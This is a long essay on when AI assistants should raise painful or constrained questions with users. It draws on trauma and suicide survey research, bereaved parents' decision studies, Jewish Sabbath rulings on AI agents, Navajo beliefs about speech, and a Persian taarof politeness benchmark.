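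Answering questions can upset people without making them regret having answered. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* (van der Velden, Bosmans and Scherpenzeel, 2013) describes a study of women who had recently suffered assault or domestic violence. During the assessment, 42% felt strong or very strong emotions, yet 98% said they would or might do it again. The paper also describes a study of 100 women with PTSD who were seeking therapy, in which 8% found the questionnaires distressing, 19% the clinical interview, and 53% talking about the trauma itself. A short text from an assistant is more like the questionnaire, but if the assistant follows a curt reply with sympathetic questions, the exchange becomes more like talking about the trauma.

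Students seem to react in much the same way. Reynolds, Anyadike-Danes and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research*, analysed answers from 469 students in Northern Ireland to a survey with explicit questions about unwanted sexual experiences. The 276 who reported such an experience since starting university saw as much benefit in the survey as the others did, and no more drawbacks. But their emotional reactions were worse, averaging 3.31 on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), compared with 3.68 for the others. Reynolds and colleagues call the lower figure neutral, which is fair, but their abstract leaves out the gap. Also, 1,760 people began the survey and the questions about how it felt were optional, so the students it upset most may well have left without answering them.

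Questions that cause little distress can also burden people in another way. In *Does Answering Survey Questions About Mental Health Cause Distress?*, Paing, O'Keefe and colleagues randomly assigned 871 adults in Australia and New Zealand to answer 40 questions about either symptoms of trauma, such as flashbacks, or their personality. Afterwards the two groups felt almost equally stressed (38.1 and 37.3 on a scale from 0 to 100). But the trauma group scored higher on whether the research had made them think about things they didn't want to think about, averaging 2.75 out of 5 compared with 1.94, a difference of 0.7 standard deviations.

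That second result matters more for an assistant. The widow might complain that the message made her think about the account when she had managed not to, and a designer who measured only her stress would miss this. Paing and colleagues also caution that they asked about symptoms rather than events, and recruited from the general population. People who are known to have been through something terrible could react quite differently.

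### Asking about suicide

People worry more about questions on suicide, because they fear that asking could plant the idea. DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, pooled the results of 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, found across 18 studies that suicidal thoughts fell slightly (by 0.13 standard deviations) after people encountered questions or other material about suicide, and that the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower.

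The fall in suicidal thoughts is weak evidence of a benefit because it comes from studies that measured the same people before and after being asked, and some of them would have felt better anyway. According to the National Elf Service's summary for clinicians, *Asking about suicide does not cause harm in fact it may help*, the questions made no difference to suicidal thoughts in the seven samples with a comparison group (7,398 people). The finding on suicide attempts is based on comparison groups, but only four of them. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who weren't, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress. They want more good randomised trials before the question is considered settled.

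It is therefore safer to conclude that asking is probably harmless than that it helps. An assistant that sees signs of suicidal thinking has little reason to avoid the subject for fear of making things worse. But the National Elf Service points out that all of Blades and colleagues' studies had ethical approval and probably had safeguards too, so the assistant should be able to direct the person to help. This doesn't settle what to do for someone who believes, as in traditional Navajo thought, that speaking of harm can bring it about.

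### When nobody has agreed to the question

The invitation to Reynolds and colleagues' survey named the subject, and students could skip any question. David DiLillo, who oversaw the analysis of 70 samples, says this sort of control is one reason well-run research does so little harm. The students also had a reason to put up with discomfort, since "To Help Others" ranked first among their motives.

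The widow asks her assistant for a train time and sees a message about a storage plan. She can decline to answer it, but only after reading it. Answering might save her money, but it would have no other benefit.

Two studies come closer to her situation. van der Velden and colleagues used a Dutch panel whose members fill in online surveys every month. Members had agreed to join the panel, but nobody asked for their specific consent to a survey about trauma. The 950 members who had been through something like a robbery, a serious accident or the death of someone close in the past two years found the trauma survey less pleasant and harder to answer than earlier ones about politics, personality or health. Most of these differences were so small that the researchers described them as often meaningless.

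The best predictor of how unpleasant people found the trauma questions was how unpleasant they had found those three ordinary surveys the year before, which explained 30% of the variation. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress didn't predict it. Some people may just dislike answering questions, so an assistant that considers only a user's history of trauma could avoid asking people who wouldn't mind.

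In the other study, Hebenstreit and DePrince invited 236 women to take part in research on women's health, and deliberately waited until they arrived for the first interview to tell them it was about abuse by a partner. Police had recently dealt with an incident involving each woman. On average, the women still agreed with statements that they had gained from the interviews and disagreed with statements that the interviews had upset them.

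This is the best evidence that an unexpected question needn't hurt. Still, the women had set aside time for an interview and were told its topic before it began, and members of the Dutch panel choose when to open a survey. An assistant can bring up a death while the user is doing something else, which neither study tested.

Agreeing to a conversation beforehand doesn't always help either. Andrea, an American mother whose baby had died some months earlier, knew what a research interview would be about and chose the time for the call. But when the interviewer called, she was furious and said, "I was doing just fine until you called." The interviewer apologised and offered to stop, but Andrea stayed on the line for a while, crying and repeating that she hadn't forgotten her baby. Others in the same research were glad to talk, and one mother said that the more she talked, the better she felt.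 The averages in large surveys are consistent with both reactions, and an assistant may not know beforehand how a particular person will react.

### Being made to decide

Andrea's interview comes from *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009), which studied parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew or withheld life support. The parents had made that decision in the nine American cases, while in the ten French cases the doctors had made it and assumed the parents' consent. The babies' prognoses were similarly poor in both countries.

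The American parents spoke of guilt. One mother, Sharon, said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt, even indirectly, and most seemed less distressed. Nora, whose son's doctors had made the decision, said she had never blamed herself.

Neither group quite wanted to leave the decision to doctors. Most of the American parents seemed satisfied to have taken part in decisions about treatment, while wishing that this one hadn't fallen to them. Denise, in France, said she preferred the doctors to decide, but also that they shouldn't be the only ones to say when to stop. Parents in both countries were much less divided about wanting to know what was happening, whoever decided.

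French and American hospitals differ in many ways, such as the American parents seeing more changes of staff and the French parents seeming to trust their doctors more. So Botti and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 468 students at Cornell University, who imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. If the doctors withdrew treatment, Julie would die. If they continued, she had a 40% chance of dying and a 60% chance of surviving with very severe disabilities. Some students made the choice themselves, and others read that the doctors had explained both options and then decided. All the students rated how well words like "upset" and "guilty" described their mood, from 1 to 9.

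| Experiment | Students who chose | Doctors explained, then chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Doctors withdraw treatment | 7.35 | 6.61 |
| 2. Doctors continue treatment | 6.97 | 6.25 |
| 3. Doctors withdraw treatment, with no firm advice | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| 3. Doctors say there is nothing else to be done | 6.81 | 6.89 |

In the first and third experiments, the figures for choosers include only those who chose to withdraw treatment, so everyone in the comparison had imagined the same death. The choosers felt worse than the others. In the first experiment they were also more confident that the decision was right, so doubt about it doesn't explain why they felt worse. Botti and colleagues think the difference comes from seeing oneself as the cause of the outcome.

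The students were as torn as the parents. They disliked having to decide, but also disliked the idea of losing the decision. In the first experiment, choosers rated how much they liked having to decide at only 1.6 out of 9, but their preference for having left it to the doctors averaged only 2.7. Students whose doctors had explained and then decided were fairly content not to have had to choose (6.5), but they were more interested than the choosers in swapping places (4.8).

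A third group in that experiment learned that the doctors were withdrawing treatment, but not that continuing it was an option. They felt as bad as the choosers did, scoring 7.53. Sparing people a decision seems to have helped only if someone told them what the alternatives were. This is a reason for an assistant not to handle everything quietly and leave the widow to discover it later.

Firm advice from the doctors removed the gap between choosers and those whose doctors decided, and Botti and colleagues suggest it as a way to let people keep the choice with less distress. The table makes this look a bit less attractive, because after firm advice the choosers' average fell by about 0.6 while the other group's rose by about 0.5. Botti and colleagues also warn that people facing such decisions are easily led. An assistant could sensibly say "I'd leave this until next week," but advice to renew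 would be more suspect if the assistant's operator earned a commission on renewals.

Spending fifteen minutes imagining a baby's death for course credit is different from living through one. The students' responses agreed with the parents', which makes the result more believable, but there were few parents, and the students may have reported what they thought a parent ought to feel.

### Deciding with someone

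Other research in France suggests that parents most like an option missing from these experiments, which is to share the decision with doctors. For *Living with a Crucial Decision* (2011), Caeymaex, Speranza and colleagues interviewed parents about three years after their babies died in intensive care. Of the 78 parents they met face to face, 31 described a decision shared with the doctors, 18 described one made by the doctors, and six described one they made alone after the doctors gave them the facts. The other 23 said that their baby had died without any decision.

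Parents valued shared decisions most. One mother recalled that when a doctor told her that her opinion mattered but the medical team had one too, she thought, "Thank god, it isn't me who has to decide." Parents also accepted decisions made by doctors if the doctors had talked to them. Most of the six parents who had decided alone felt abandoned, though the group is too small to support a strong conclusion. "They left us really completely alone," one father said.

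*Perceived role in end-of-life decision making in the NICU* also measured the grief of these 78 parents with a standard questionnaire. Those who remembered a shared decision had lower grief scores than the others. The statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.05), and the cause could run the other way, because parents who are coping better may remember their doctors more kindly. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that any involvement in a terrible decision leaves people worse off.

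A decision about a storage plan is much less serious than one about a ventilator, and most of an assistant's questions concern things people would barely remember a month later. Guilt is the harm most likely to carry over to these smaller decisions. If the widow taps yes and loses twenty years of photographs, she will have done it herself, and her approval will be in the assistant's log. A bare "Shall I cancel it?" also resembles the way those six parents had to decide, with some or all of the facts but no help.

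These studies don't show that the assistant should decide for the widow. The doctors in France were experts with recognised authority, and the parents who felt better had trusted them. The assistant lacks that authority and, in most cases, has no need to act. It can often spare her a decision that evening by leaving the plan as it is and telling her that it stands but she can still change it.

### A kind question that is also a reminder

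Some people would rather not hear about the plan at all, and shops have faced the same problem on a much larger scale. In 2019 Bloom & Wild, a British online florist, emailed customers to ask whether they wanted to opt out of its Mother's Day promotions. An adult whose mother had died, or a woman who had lost a child, could avoid weeks of cheerful advertising with one click. Customers praised the idea, and many other companies copied it.

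Then people began to complain about the opt-out emails. The emails were meant to spare people reminders of Mother's Day, but each one was itself a reminder. Someone who had been trying not to think about the day was now getting them from many of the shops they had bought from, often before the promotions had started.

Only about 5% of people who receive an email offering to opt them out of Mother's Day marketing accept. The figures come from marketing firms, which have some interest in showing that these emails are well received, and no independent researcher seems to have confirmed them. Even if 5% is right, it doesn't measure how many people the emails hurt. Some of the other 95% have no reason to mind Mother's Day. Others may have found the email painful and deleted it, or may not have wanted to tell a florist that their mother was dead.

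People who do opt out may still be better off for getting the email, because one reminder replaces several. The same reasoning can roughly guide an assistant. If it expects to raise a dozen matters about the husband's accounts over the next few months, asking the widow once whether she would like to leave them all until spring could spare her many reminders. But if the storage plan is the only matter, asking whether she wants to be asked just adds another message about him. A setting she can find herself avoids the reminder, but grieving people are unlikely to go looking through menus.

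Anyone can ignore the opt-out emails, and nothing changes. If they still hurt some people, then the subject alone can hurt, and an assistant can't make every painful message harmless by adding "You don't need to do anything."

### Separating the topic from the demand

Asking a widow "Your husband's storage plan renews tomorrow. Shall I cancel it?" brings up her husband and also makes her responsible for a decision. Research on trauma and suicide is mostly about raising painful topics, and suggests that people can usually bear this when they have some control and see a point to it. The comparison of American and French parents is about responsibility for decisions. All of them had lost a baby after doctors withdrew or withheld life support, and the ones who had to decide seem to have suffered more. There is a reasonable case for worrying more about demanding a decision than about mentioning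 a death, but it combines studies of people in very different situations.

An experiment with assistants could test it directly. Researchers would recruit people bereaved within the past year who were willing to let an assistant help with household paperwork for a couple of months. Participants would know that it might raise any household matter, much as members of the Dutch panel know that a survey could be about anything, and they could leave whenever they liked. The assistant would then send four kinds of message while they were busy with something else:

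| | Notice | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **About the person who died** | "Your husband's storage plan renews on Friday. You can get a refund for two weeks." | The same facts, then "Shall I cancel it or keep it?" |
| **About something ordinary** | "Your music subscription renews on Friday. You can get a refund for two weeks." | The same facts, then "Shall I cancel it or keep it?" |

The renewals should be real, because nobody feels much guilt over a pretend one, but the researchers would need to keep copies of everything and reverse any choice on request. They should measure stress straight away and the next day, along with Paing and colleagues' item about unwanted thoughts. They should also ask, as Botti and colleagues did, how much people liked their own position and how much they would have preferred the other. If they asked only the first question, they could find that people are happier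 without decisions and miss that people still want to make them.

If the notice about the husband hurts as much as the decision about him, the hurt comes from the topic, and rewording questions as notices will help little. If the decision hurts clearly more, and the gap is wider than it is for the music subscription, then being asked to decide adds to the hurt. A fifth condition would also be useful, in which the assistant says nothing about some matters and lists them in a log. Participants would read the log at the end and say which matters they wished they had heard about, which would give some idea of how much people resent not being told.

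Paing and colleagues had about 430 people in each group when they ruled out a difference in distress of more than 0.2 standard deviations. With five groups of that size, the experiment would need over 2,000 recently bereaved volunteers. If each person instead received every kind of message in random order, about 325 might be enough, which is the number Paing and colleagues calculated for an experiment of that design. But one bad message could affect how people react to the next, so the researchers would have to space the messages out.

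They should also report how many people each message upset badly, because the averages could hide them.

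## Religious observance and traditional belief

A question can be inappropriate even if it doesn't upset the person asked. An observant Jew may feel no distress when asked to approve a payment on a Saturday and still not be free to approve it. Some traditional Navajo people object to questions about illness or death because they believe that speaking of a misfortune can bring it about. An experiment that measured only distress could miss both problems.

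### Why the widow can't tap "yes"

Halakha, or Jewish law, forbids 39 kinds of work on the Sabbath, including kindling a fire, building and writing. Phones came much later, so rabbis have had to decide which of these, if any, pressing a button involves.

An old-fashioned light bulb is the easier case, because its filament glows with heat and rabbis treat that as kindling. Phones have no filament, and Peninei Halakha's *Electricity and Electrical Appliances*, part of an Orthodox guide by Rabbi Eliezer Melamed, describes a long dispute about such devices. Rav Kook classed electricity as a kind of fire, because people can harness its power in the same way. The rabbi known as Hazon Ish argued that someone who completes a circuit builds a working device. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach and Eliezer Waldenberg rejected both arguments and thought that using such a device breaks only a later rabbinic rule.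 The dispute affects how much leeway people have in an emergency, but all of these rabbis would tell the widow not to use her phone on an ordinary Saturday.

Conservative Judaism, a less strict movement, also forbids using phones on the Sabbath, but for a different reason. Its law committee voted 17 to 2, with two abstentions, for a ruling by Nevins (2012), *The Use of Electrical and Electronic Devices on Shabbat*, which is more lenient about lights but forbids devices that record data, such as smartphones. Speaking to the assistant wouldn't avoid the problem, since Rabbi Michael Avraham, in *Computer program as a Sabbath gentile*, told a reader that operating a smart home by voice on the Sabbath is also forbidden.

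### Asking another person

If the widow can't answer, the assistant might ask someone who can. This is often a good remedy for a grieving user, but on the Sabbath it conflicts with another rule. A Jew may not ask a non-Jew to do forbidden work (*melakha* in Hebrew) on their behalf, even though the non-Jew is free to do it. Peninei Halakha's *Asking a Non-Jew to Do Melakha on Shabbat* gives two reasons. The medieval commentator Rashi thought that the request makes the non-Jew a sort of proxy for the Jew. Maimonides worried that people who get their work done this way will take the day less seriously and end up doing the work themselves. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Prohibition of Amira Le-Nochri Instructing a Gentile to Perform Prohibited Melakhot* adds another of Rashi's explanations, that talking about such work is itself unfit for the day.

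The ban also covers a request made on Friday for work on Saturday. The widow therefore can't ask a non-Jewish neighbour on Friday to spend Saturday approving whatever her assistant raises, at least if approving means using a phone or computer on her behalf. She couldn't rely on a Jewish sister who doesn't keep the Sabbath either, because Melamed's guide says an observant Jew may not benefit from another Jew's breach of it. She may be allowed to put someone in charge of the accounts if she doesn't ask for anything to be done on a Saturday. Jews have long handed clothes to a non-Jewish launderer on Friday, knowing that the work would continue into the Sabbath. Her rabbi would have to decide whether managing a dead man's storage plan is similar enough.

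A Jew also may not give instructions on Saturday for work to be done after nightfall. OU Torah's *Amira l'Akum* explains that the work itself would be allowed by then, but arranging it means pursuing one's own affairs on the day of rest. So an assistant that tells the widow, "I won't do anything until tonight. I just need to know what you'd like," would still be asking her to do household business on the Sabbath.

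### Hints

Peninei Halakha's *Making Use of a Melakha Performed on Shabbat for a Jew* explains that a Jew may sometimes hint instead of making a request. Someone who needs more light may remark to a non-Jew that reading and housework are hard in such a dim room, but may not say, "Do me a favor – there is not enough light in the room," or point at the lamp. Asking for a favour or pointing counts as a command, whereas the remark only reports a fact and the listener decides independently whether to help.

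The second condition is that the Jew may not use the new light to do something that was impossible before. If the room was bright enough for eating but too dark for reading, they may go on eating but may not start reading. Turning off a light is easier to accept, because a person who sleeps better in the dark benefits only from the absence of light.

Other authorities are stricter about hints. OU Torah forbids hinting as well as telling, and the Steinsaltz Center allows hints only where there is a need. In another answer, Avraham cites the Rema, a sixteenth-century authority, as allowing hints in exactly the cases where telling is allowed. The rules loosen when a great deal is at stake. If a house is on fire, a Jew may announce that whoever puts it out "will not lose", although a promise of reward is normally too close to an instruction.

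If requests only point to reasons that already exist, as Weltman holds, it is hard to see why a hint should differ from a request. Melamed's answer depends on who makes the decision. A neighbour who hears that the room is dim can ignore the remark and go home. An assistant that turns up the lights whenever someone says the room is dim works much like a switch, so hinting to it would probably count as a voice command.

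### When stopping to ask is the wrong

Danger to life overrides all of these restrictions and any duty to seek permission. In a passage of the Babylonian Talmud reproduced by the online library Sefaria, someone who sees a child fall into the sea should spread a net and pull the child out, and doesn't need a court's permission to do so, even though the net will also catch fish, which is forbidden work.

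The Jerusalem Talmud is much harsher about asking. Din Online (2012) quotes it as saying that, in a rescue, whoever acts quickly deserves praise, the rabbi who receives a question is disgraceful, and "the one who asks is a murderer." The patient may get worse while everyone waits for the answer. The rabbi is also at fault for not having taught people beforehand that saving a life comes first. Melamed tells students not to bring such urgent questions.

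Some questions are still appropriate. Peninei Halakha's *Sick People and Saving Lives* says that people who can't tell whether a patient is in danger should ask a doctor, nurse or medic. They need the facts rather than a rabbi's permission. Where it is less clear that life is at stake, consulting a rabbi can be a duty. Din Online (2024) raises the case of a fire that threatens only a man's possessions, though losing them might give him a heart attack.

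An assistant that monitors an elderly user for falls could follow a similar pattern. It could establish during setup that it will call an ambulance if the user falls and doesn't respond, so it never has to ask somebody lying on the floor, "Shall I call for help?" The widow's photographs don't qualify for this exception, however much they matter to her. Losing them might count as the kind of major loss that justifies a stronger hint to a neighbour, but an assistant shouldn't decide that for her.

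### Leaving an agent running

The widow may still arrange things on Friday for a machine to carry out. In March 2026, Axios' *Can Jews run AI on Shabbat?* reported on a viral question on X about whether a Jew may let an AI agent run over the Sabbath if the last prompt was on Friday afternoon. Some users had already faced this question. J., a Californian Jewish newspaper, published an article by an observant writer who didn't know whether to pause a news-clipping agent on Saturdays.

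Rabbis have approached the question through older machines. The Talmud discusses a man who puts wheat into a water mill on Friday and leaves it grinding into the Sabbath. Rava forbade this because the mill's noise detracts from the honour of the day and may make people think the owner is at work. Rav Yosef allowed it because the man started the mill before the Sabbath. Where there is no established local custom, the cautious practice is to follow Rava, but people may rely on Rav Yosef when they would otherwise lose money.

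Vending machines raised a different problem in the early twentieth century because they complete sales on the Sabbath itself. Some authorities objected that this made the owner a party to those sales. Others replied that the owner had set everything up earlier and that the customer started each purchase, and their view became the custom. Many later authorities were also lenient about online shops. A few were less comfortable because an online seller still has to pack and ship the order, whereas the owner of a stocked vending machine has nothing left to do.

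Timers were harder to justify than the mill in one respect, since a lamp on a timer may first come on during the Sabbath. Most authorities now accept them, partly because everybody knows that lights come on by themselves. OU Torah's *Will AI Re-Write the 39 Melachos?* allows lights on a timer but not a television, on the grounds that a television would disgrace the day. Some authorities also distinguish a household's comforts from a business that keeps running.

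An agent that only sorts news articles looks much like a timer. One that shops looks less like a vending machine, because the agent, rather than a customer, starts the purchase on its owner's behalf. A familiar kind of agent should also be easier to defend than a new one, since people used to it won't assume that its owner is working.

The rabbis disagree about how much this matters. Dani Pattiz, a student at the Reform movement's seminary, answered yes to the viral question, telling Axios that religious Jews already set up devices in advance to do the work. Nevins, whose 2012 ruling covered phones, told Axios that machines don't have to rest on the Sabbath, but presented this as an argument people make. Even if running an agent is technically allowed, an observant Jew might avoid it because it appears to break the law or spoils the spirit of the day.

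A more basic dispute is about whose act the agent's work is. Avraham sees no difference between a robot and a timer, and thinks the reasons for not instructing a non-Jew don't apply to either. The reader who had asked mentioned a contrary ruling, attributed to Rabbi Feinstein, that programming a robot is like instructing a non-Jew. If that is right, the widow's Friday instructions would be forbidden for the same reason as her request to the neighbour. Nevins (2019) asked whether Jews are liable for Sabbath work that machines do for them. According to Scribe Quarterly (2025), the Conservative movement adopted the resulting opinion, which leaves liability with the person who appointed the machine. On that view, more independence in the software wouldn't obviously excuse its owner.

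An assistant's autonomy might even add a duty. JNS's *Do Shabbat rules apply to smart devices?* describes a symposium in Jerusalem in May 2026 at which Daniel Turgeman asked whether a smart home that acts of its own accord avoids breaking the Sabbath, or whether it has to rest like the ox and donkey in the biblical commandment. In a podcast advertised by ChabadInfo's *May I Have An AI Agent Or Robot Perform Work For Me*, Rabbi Yosef Braun of Brooklyn took up another open question, whether Rava's worry about noise concerned the sound itself or the public's awareness that work is going on. On the second meaning, a silent agent that answers the widow's email on Saturday morning would count as noisy if her friends from synagogue received the replies.

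### A prompt that nobody can answer

Many authorities let a website stay active over the Sabbath provided that no human intervenes that day. If an agent's work is acceptable on the same grounds, a confirmation prompt would break the condition, because the task could continue only if a person responded. This is an inference from the rule for websites, not a published ruling. Muse, which asks for approval at every checkout, could find a pair of shoes on Saturday morning but would have to wait until nightfall for an observant user to approve the purchase.

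An agent for an observant user must therefore be able to finish each task, or stop safely, without a reply. On Friday, it should check which tasks might need confirmation the next day, and either get her answer while she can still give it or leave those tasks for Sunday. With standing permission, the widow's assistant could pay for the storage plan on Saturday, much as a timer turns on a lamp. Without that permission, it should not commit her to anything or send reminders.

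Programmers have proposed both kinds of arrangement. Product Hunt's *Shabbat.md* describes a file that sets out what a coding agent may do when its user is "unavailable to supervise" and when the agent must rest too. In *feat*, a code change offered to an open-source agent project, the developer jonazri (2026) wrote a "Shabbat mode" that stops all activity from sunset on Friday and stores incoming messages until the Sabbath ends. The proposal is now closed. Complete silence is easier to get right and avoids most of the disputes about mills and timers. But in the version of the widow's case where her card has expired, an agent in that mode would let the photographs be lost.

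### Words that can cause harm

In 1988 Joseph Carrese, a young doctor, told a middle-aged Navajo man through an interpreter that he had diabetes, then explained the medication and the risks of not taking it. The man sat in silence, then walked out and never came back. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, where Carrese now works, other patients also refused treatment after such warnings. Carrese later learned that many traditional Navajo people believe language shapes reality, so a doctor who describes the harm untreated diabetes can do may help cause it.

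Carrese and Lorna Rhodes later interviewed 34 Navajo men and women, eight of them health workers trained in Western medicine. Health Progress' *Trends and Ideas* (1995) summarises the results. The interviewees described an ideal of thinking and talking "in the Beauty Way", which keeps attention on the positive. Carrese and Rhodes asked 22 of them about advance care planning, in which people decide what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. Nineteen (86%) thought it a dangerous violation of traditional values, and three found it somewhat acceptable. Ten considered the subject too dangerous to discuss.

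The study shows that the objection exists and is serious, but not how common it is. Carrese and Rhodes called the perspective traditional but widely held, based on interviews in one part of the Navajo reservation three decades ago. Later summaries have sometimes made the result sound broader. For example, CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, gives the 86% as a share of everyone interviewed, although the figure excludes 12 of the 34 people interviewed.

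Someone who holds this belief would think that a question such as "Shall I add cover in case your father dies before the trip?" puts their father at risk, as well as reminding them of death. A designer who estimates the harm of each question might record only a few moments of unease, and the user would think the designer had left out the main harm. The research on suicide questions suggests that asking is probably harmless, but it doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns whether a question changes what a person thinks or does, and the traditional belief is that words can change what happens to a person.

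An assistant can also offend by naming someone who has died. Stanford Medicine's *Informed Consent*, a guide for clinicians who treat older American Indians, warns that in some traditions speaking a dead person's name may delay their spirit's journey to the next world. An assistant that includes the name in every reminder about an account would repeat the offence.

### The indirect approach

In follow-up work published in 2000, Carrese and Rhodes described less direct ways for doctors to raise such matters. Johns Hopkins Medicine lists their main recommendations as putting medical information in positive terms, involving family members and traditional healers, and preparing patients before giving them potentially upsetting news. For example, a doctor might say that people who take a medicine usually keep their sight, without describing blindness. Stanford Medicine also advises allowing plenty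 of time, because a patient may want to consult clan leaders or relatives, and a healer may consider only certain dates suitable for a procedure.

Much of this could apply to an assistant. It could tell the traveller, "This ticket can be moved to any date without a fee," and not mention death. But positive wording can leave out something the person needs to know. A traveller who hears only that the ticket is flexible may not realise that the hotel isn't. The doctor's version is riskier because a patient who has never heard about blindness may see little reason to take the medicine. So an assistant should use positive wording when it can still convey the choice accurately, and shouldn't treat agreement to a vague statement as permission for a drastic act.

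Asking early doesn't help here, though it solves much of the Sabbath problem. If the widow's assistant asks on Thursday what to do on Saturday, the question breaks no Sabbath rule. But advance care planning already involves asking healthy people early to imagine losing the ability to speak, and most of the people Carrese and Rhodes interviewed objected to that. An assistant that asked at setup, "What should happen to your accounts if you die?", would mean to be considerate but would only offend sooner. Waiting doesn't help much either, because the same direct question about a father's death would be dangerous on any day.

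The two cases also differ in how much rewording the question helps. The widow is still not allowed to answer a question about Saturday's payment on Saturday, even if it is worded positively. For a traditional Navajo user, the wording may be most of what matters.

### Misjudging what someone believes

Neither community has a single view. Even on the question of agents, a Reform student and an Orthodox rabbi may give different answers, and J. reports that the Skverer Hasidim of New York have banned AI altogether. Health Progress notes that some Navajo people "may be comfortable with and even expect frank discussion" of medical risks. A doctor who only hints at those risks withholds information they want. *End-of-life issues in the acute and critically ill patient*, a clinical review, warns against assuming that everyone in a culture holds its typical views and recommends assessing each person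 individually.

Assuming that someone is observant can also be an insult. Suppose an assistant pauses every Friday evening for a user called Cohen, who left religion years ago and does most of her banking at weekends. She loses a day of service each week because of her surname, and may find it creepy that the software used it this way. A Navajo engineer who gets vaguer answers about insurance than her colleagues do has much the same complaint. Carrese came back from the reservation wary of "the trap of making assumptions", which an assistant can easily fall into when it infers a user's religion.

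A stronger objection came from health workers interviewed in 1995 who had trained in Western medicine and worked for the Indian Health Service, the US government's health agency for American Indians. They said staff somehow need to raise living wills and powers of attorney "with every patient". Federal law encourages adults to write such documents, while the agency's policy is to respect traditional beliefs when talking about death, so staff had to satisfy both.

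Not asking also has drawbacks. *Testing a Culturally Tailored Advance Care Planning Intervention (MY WAY)*, a 2023 research protocol, reports that American Indians and Alaska Natives are half as likely as white Americans to have a living will or a health care power of attorney, and more likely to receive futile treatment at the end of life. In one study of 270 people on the plains, 93% had never heard of a living will. Those people hadn't rejected the idea on traditional grounds, and they might have welcomed a question that a doctor held back out of respect.

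Other people know what they want but distrust paperwork. Stanford Medicine's *Advance Directives* describes a survey of 50 American Indians over 55 at a city clinic in California. Only one had a written directive, and he had made it to keep a particular relative from having any say. Stanford Medicine links the low number to a history of misused signed documents and to confidence that families will take care of such decisions. An assistant that asks for a recorded "yes" might meet the same distrust, however well it rewords the question.

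"With every patient" need not mean in the same words or on the first visit. Clinicians disagree about what to do when a patient has refused to hear more. *Ethical reflection*, a 2025 article on palliative care, discusses a man it calls Mr B. Under ordinary medical ethics, a doctor would probably leave the subject alone unless Mr B raised it. In palliative care, as the article presents it, clinicians would take a more active approach but never force him to talk about it now. An assistant has less reason than a doctor to return to an unwelcome subject, because it rarely has anything so important to discuss. If a user has dismissed a question about travel cover, the assistant can leave a plainly labelled page about cover where the user can find it.

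## Can an assistant learn when not to ask?

No developer could list every question that would offend somebody, so an assistant would have to learn much of what not to ask from examples, as people do. Etiquette is a fair test of whether it can learn this way. Linguists have a theory of why requests can be rude, and researchers have measured how well language models follow one particularly demanding form of etiquette.

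### Why requests need softening

In 1978 the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published a theory of politeness based on "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish for others' approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it presses them to do something. The bill-splitting assistant's question also threatens the diner's positive face by implying doubt about their honesty.

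Brown and Levinson expressed the seriousness of such a threat as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. As W rises, speakers move from blunt requests to friendly ones, then apologetic ones, then hints. If W is high enough, they say nothing, as an assistant does when it chooses not to ask.

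The theory fits people who want favours better than it fits assistants, because someone who keeps quiet to protect another person's face gives up a favour, while an assistant that keeps quiet may cost the user a refund. An assistant that sees only a $30 renewal will also set R far too low for the widow.

Other scholars dispute whether the theory holds in every culture, and people differ even within one. In 2007 a man asked an online forum how he and his wife could politely turn down someone who wanted to stay with them. Mother Jones' *askers vs guessers* (2010) quotes Andrea Donderi's reply. In what Donderi called Ask Culture, people grow up thinking they may ask for anything, as long as they accept that the answer may be no. In Guess Culture, they avoid asking unless they are fairly sure of a yes. A longer extract in *Ask Culture vs Guess Culture* adds that guessers put out "delicate feelers",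 which can make the request unnecessary.

This was a forum comment rather than research, but it describes a real difficulty for an assistant. An asker can easily say no to "Shall I book the restaurant for Saturday?" A guesser may take the same question as a sign that the assistant expects a yes, or wonder why it couldn't work out the answer. Donderi was describing families rather than nations, so an assistant can't tell from where a user lives whether they are an asker or a guesser.

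### A test of Persian manners

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Iranian taxi driver who tells a passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank the driver and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying.

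Sadr and colleagues built a test of 450 role-play scenarios on 12 topics, such as gifts, compliments, invitations and paying the bill. Each scenario gives a place, two roles, some background and an opening remark, and the model replies in its role. Taarof is expected in 70% of the scenarios and out of place in the rest, as when a colleague offers a traditional drink and refusing would seem disrespectful. Five native speakers reviewed all the scenarios. The researchers used GPT-4 to rate whether each reply did what custom required, and its ratings matched human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50.

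The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people.

| Who replied | Correct when custom calls for taarof | Correct when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

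The models did about as well as foreigners. They had the most trouble with compliments and with making requests, a skill an assistant needs when it asks for something. Ordinary politeness didn't help much. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were what an Iranian would expect. In one scenario, a friend agrees to lend money. Llama 3 thanked the friend and asked how much it could have, when it should first have asked whether the friend was really comfortable lending it. In some cultures, then, asking an extra question can be the polite thing to do.

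The models did much better when Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points. The models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English responses showed, so an Iranian who writes to an assistant in English may get less polite responses than one who writes in Persian.

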